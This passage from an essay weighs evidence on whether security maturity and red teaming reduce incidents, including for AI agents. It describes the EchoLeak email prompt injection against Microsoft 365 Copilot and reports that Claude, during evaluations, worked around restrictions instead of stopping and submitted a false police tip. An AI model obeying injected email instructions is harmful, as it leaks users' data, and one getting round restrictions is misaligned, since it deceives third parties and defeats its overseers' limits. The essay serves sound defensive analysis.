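| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% |

When requirements were ambiguous, a company's maturity level made little difference to the severity of defects during development. This is a bad sign for AI agents, since a requirement like "treat honest customers generously and don't get fooled" is very ambiguous. But after release, higher levels went with fewer severe defects whether or not the requirements were clear.

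Because the company's level mostly rose over the 20 years, anything else that improved in that time could account for part of the result. The researchers checked for effects of team experience, turnover and size, but not for the passage of time. Both this study and the one from 2000 also cover a single company. El Emam and Birk (1999), in *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*, used projects from around the world. Their process scores predicted several aspects of project performance at organisations with more than 50 IT staff. At smaller ones, they found only that the design process score was linked to finishing on schedule. A small supplier's level may therefore predict its project performance less well than a large supplier's does.

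These studies are decent evidence that better processes improve ordinary software, but none of them counted successful attacks. Attackers look for defects deliberately, unlike the users of the inventory system, who came across them by accident.

### What insurers found

Insurers have data on security incidents that few academics can obtain. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* matched companies' answers to a security questionnaire with a year of claims and notices of possible claims, from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the analysts calculated a "signal strength":

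signal strength = share of companies without the control that had an event ÷ share of companies with it that did

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had events twice as often.

| Control | Signal strength | Companies with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings | 5.58 | 96% |
| Tools that manage administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| A target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
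| Phishing tests at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| A target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

The 5.58 ratio may rest on few events, because only 4% of companies lacked the control. Suppose there were 1,000 companies, and 2% of those with the control had an event. The 40 companies without it would have had only four or five events, and a couple more or fewer would change the ratio a great deal. Those 40 would probably also lack many other precautions.

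Marsh McLennan examined each control in isolation, and some results probably reflect something other than the control itself. Patching high-severity flaws quickly was more strongly linked to fewer events than patching critical ones quickly, probably because the 24% of companies with the stricter target are unusually careful in general. Two questions about multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, had signal strengths of about 0.85, meaning that companies that answered yes had slightly more events. Companies that answered yes to all three questions on the subject had fewer events, with a combined signal strength of 1.44.

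Exaggerated answers could also distort the results. If careless companies claim a control they don't have, their incidents are counted with those of companies that do have it, and the control looks less useful than it is.

Marsh McLennan's 2025 study is more directly about red teaming. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the study covered thousands of organisations, and that those running red-team tests and tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack, had consistently better outcomes. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* reports that companies that regularly hold tabletop exercises and breach drills were 13% less likely to have a material event, which is a signal strength of about 1.15 in the earlier study's terms.

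A drill prepares people to respond to a breach, so it is not obvious why it would prevent one. Marsh McLennan suggests that planning encourages good habits and investment in other controls. Companies that hold drills may also have been careful already. Neither explanation supports predicting that a company that starts red teaming will have 13% fewer incidents. If the effect on AI incidents were this small, the hypothetical study described earlier would need nearly 8,000 companies at each level to detect it.

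### Why better-protected companies can look worse

Large companies have more money for security, but they also attract more attackers. In the Israeli survey, more than 80% of large firms with high revenues, high-risk businesses or a major internet presence had to handle a cyberattack within a year, compared with 20% of small firms with little presence online. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

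| | High maturity | Low maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies with an incident | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Small companies with an incident | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All companies with an incident | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

Mature companies have fewer incidents than less mature companies of similar size, but more overall, because most of them are large and large companies have more incidents. For AI, a fair comparison would also have to account for how many agents a company runs, how many strangers can send messages to those agents, and what the agents are allowed to do.

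Incidents also prompt companies to buy security products. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries. It counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detection and recovery, each organisation's products covered.

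| Average functions covered | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, before the attacks | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| 2022, after the attacks | 2.42 | 1.93 |

The 2018 figures were almost the same for organisations that later disclosed an attack and those that didn't, so a count of security products would not have helped predict these attacks. This is more troubling for maturity scores than the 2022 figures, which on their own would suggest that organisations with broader security suffer more attacks. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference, and the figures show which products an organisation owned but not how well it used them.

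Gandal and colleagues tried to remove this reverse effect. In their raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. They then used the government directive, issued in 2017, as an instrument, meaning something that affects how many precautions a firm takes but does not otherwise affect its incidents. Firms that had fully implemented the directive used an average of 15.8 of the survey's 20 precautions, compared with 14.7 for the rest. In the year covered, 42% of them had to handle an incident, compared with 49% of the rest. Dividing this 7-point gap by the 1.1 extra precautions gives a crude estimate that each precaution lowers the chance of an incident by about 6 percentage points.

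The full model also adjusts for firm size, industry and internet use. For the riskiest firms, adopting all six basic precautions, such as keeping software up to date, reduced the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

This is the best evidence here that security programmes prevent incidents, but the instrument isn't perfect. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and a vigilant firm may also train its staff better or set up its software more carefully. The estimated effect of the precautions would then include some of the effect of vigilance. That matters less for a maturity model, since vigilance is much of what it is meant to measure. The link between formal certification and technical security looks weaker. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators in which certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the main international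 standard for managing information security, had mixed effects.

Better detection can also raise the number of recorded incidents. A company that suffers 10 incidents a year and notices 30% of them records 3. If it then cuts incidents to 6 a year and notices 80% of them, it records about 5, more than before even though fewer occurred. The Israeli survey counted any attack a firm had to handle, including failed attempts, and only about a tenth of the affected firms reported harm. The retailer would face the same problem with wrongful refunds, since a company that never audits its refund agent will report very few. A fair study would have auditors check the same number of refunds at every company.

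### Tested products that still failed

Some failures have happened at companies that would probably score well for testing. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An outsider could have sent an email that made Copilot leak data without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft said no customers were affected.

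Microsoft had one of the most experienced AI red teams, and prompt injection through email was already a well-known danger. A security advisory describes a flaw and its repair but not what the company's own testers had tried, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft's testers missed the flaw or never tested that route. Aim reported the flaw in January, and Microsoft took about five months to fix it fully. As far as anyone knows, outside testers found it before criminals did, so it would not appear in an insurer's claims data.

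In Anthropic's case, some of the failures happened during the tests. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

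Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tests revealed behaviour that the company needed to know about, but it failed to contain and monitor them properly. Asking how often a company red-teams its models would not reveal that failure. A maturity assessment that covers monitoring and incident response might, if the assessor asked whether those controls also apply to the company's own experiments.

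The libexpat flaw is a clearer case of testing that missed something, since the library's existing fuzz tests had not found it.

### The case for testing anyway

Each of these cases was included because something failed, so they can't show how often testing works. Suppose the retailer's red team finds and fixes 18 of 20 serious flaws before launch, and a fraudster later uses one of the other two. The news may report the fraud but won't report the 18 repaired flaws, so judging the red team by the fraud alone would overlook most of what it achieved.

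This defence works equally well for useless programmes, since any quiet year can count as a success. The retailer can do better by keeping proof that each of the 18 attacks worked on the real agent before the repair and failed afterwards. A company with dozens of AI tools could go further by choosing half of them at random for red teaming first, then having auditors count confirmed losses from both halves over the next six months. This would avoid most of the problems of size, budget and reverse causation, because all the tools belong to the same company and are selected for testing at random.

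Maturity may matter most for how quickly a company notices and fixes a failure. If a fraud ring gets 50 wrongful $40 refunds a day, the retailer loses $2,000 a day. A retailer that stops it after two days loses $4,000, while one that takes 60 days loses $120,000 to the same flaw. A study that recorded only whether each retailer had an incident would count the two cases the same.

There is little evidence yet on whether higher maturity and more testing go with fewer incidents. Marsh McLennan's result on fast patching is consistent with such a link, but companies reported their target patching time on the questionnaire, not how long patching took. Response times should be easier to study than prevention, because companies that investigate an incident usually work out when it began, when someone noticed it and when the repair was complete. A buyer can ask a supplier for those three dates for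 its last few serious incidents, whatever maturity level the supplier has reached.
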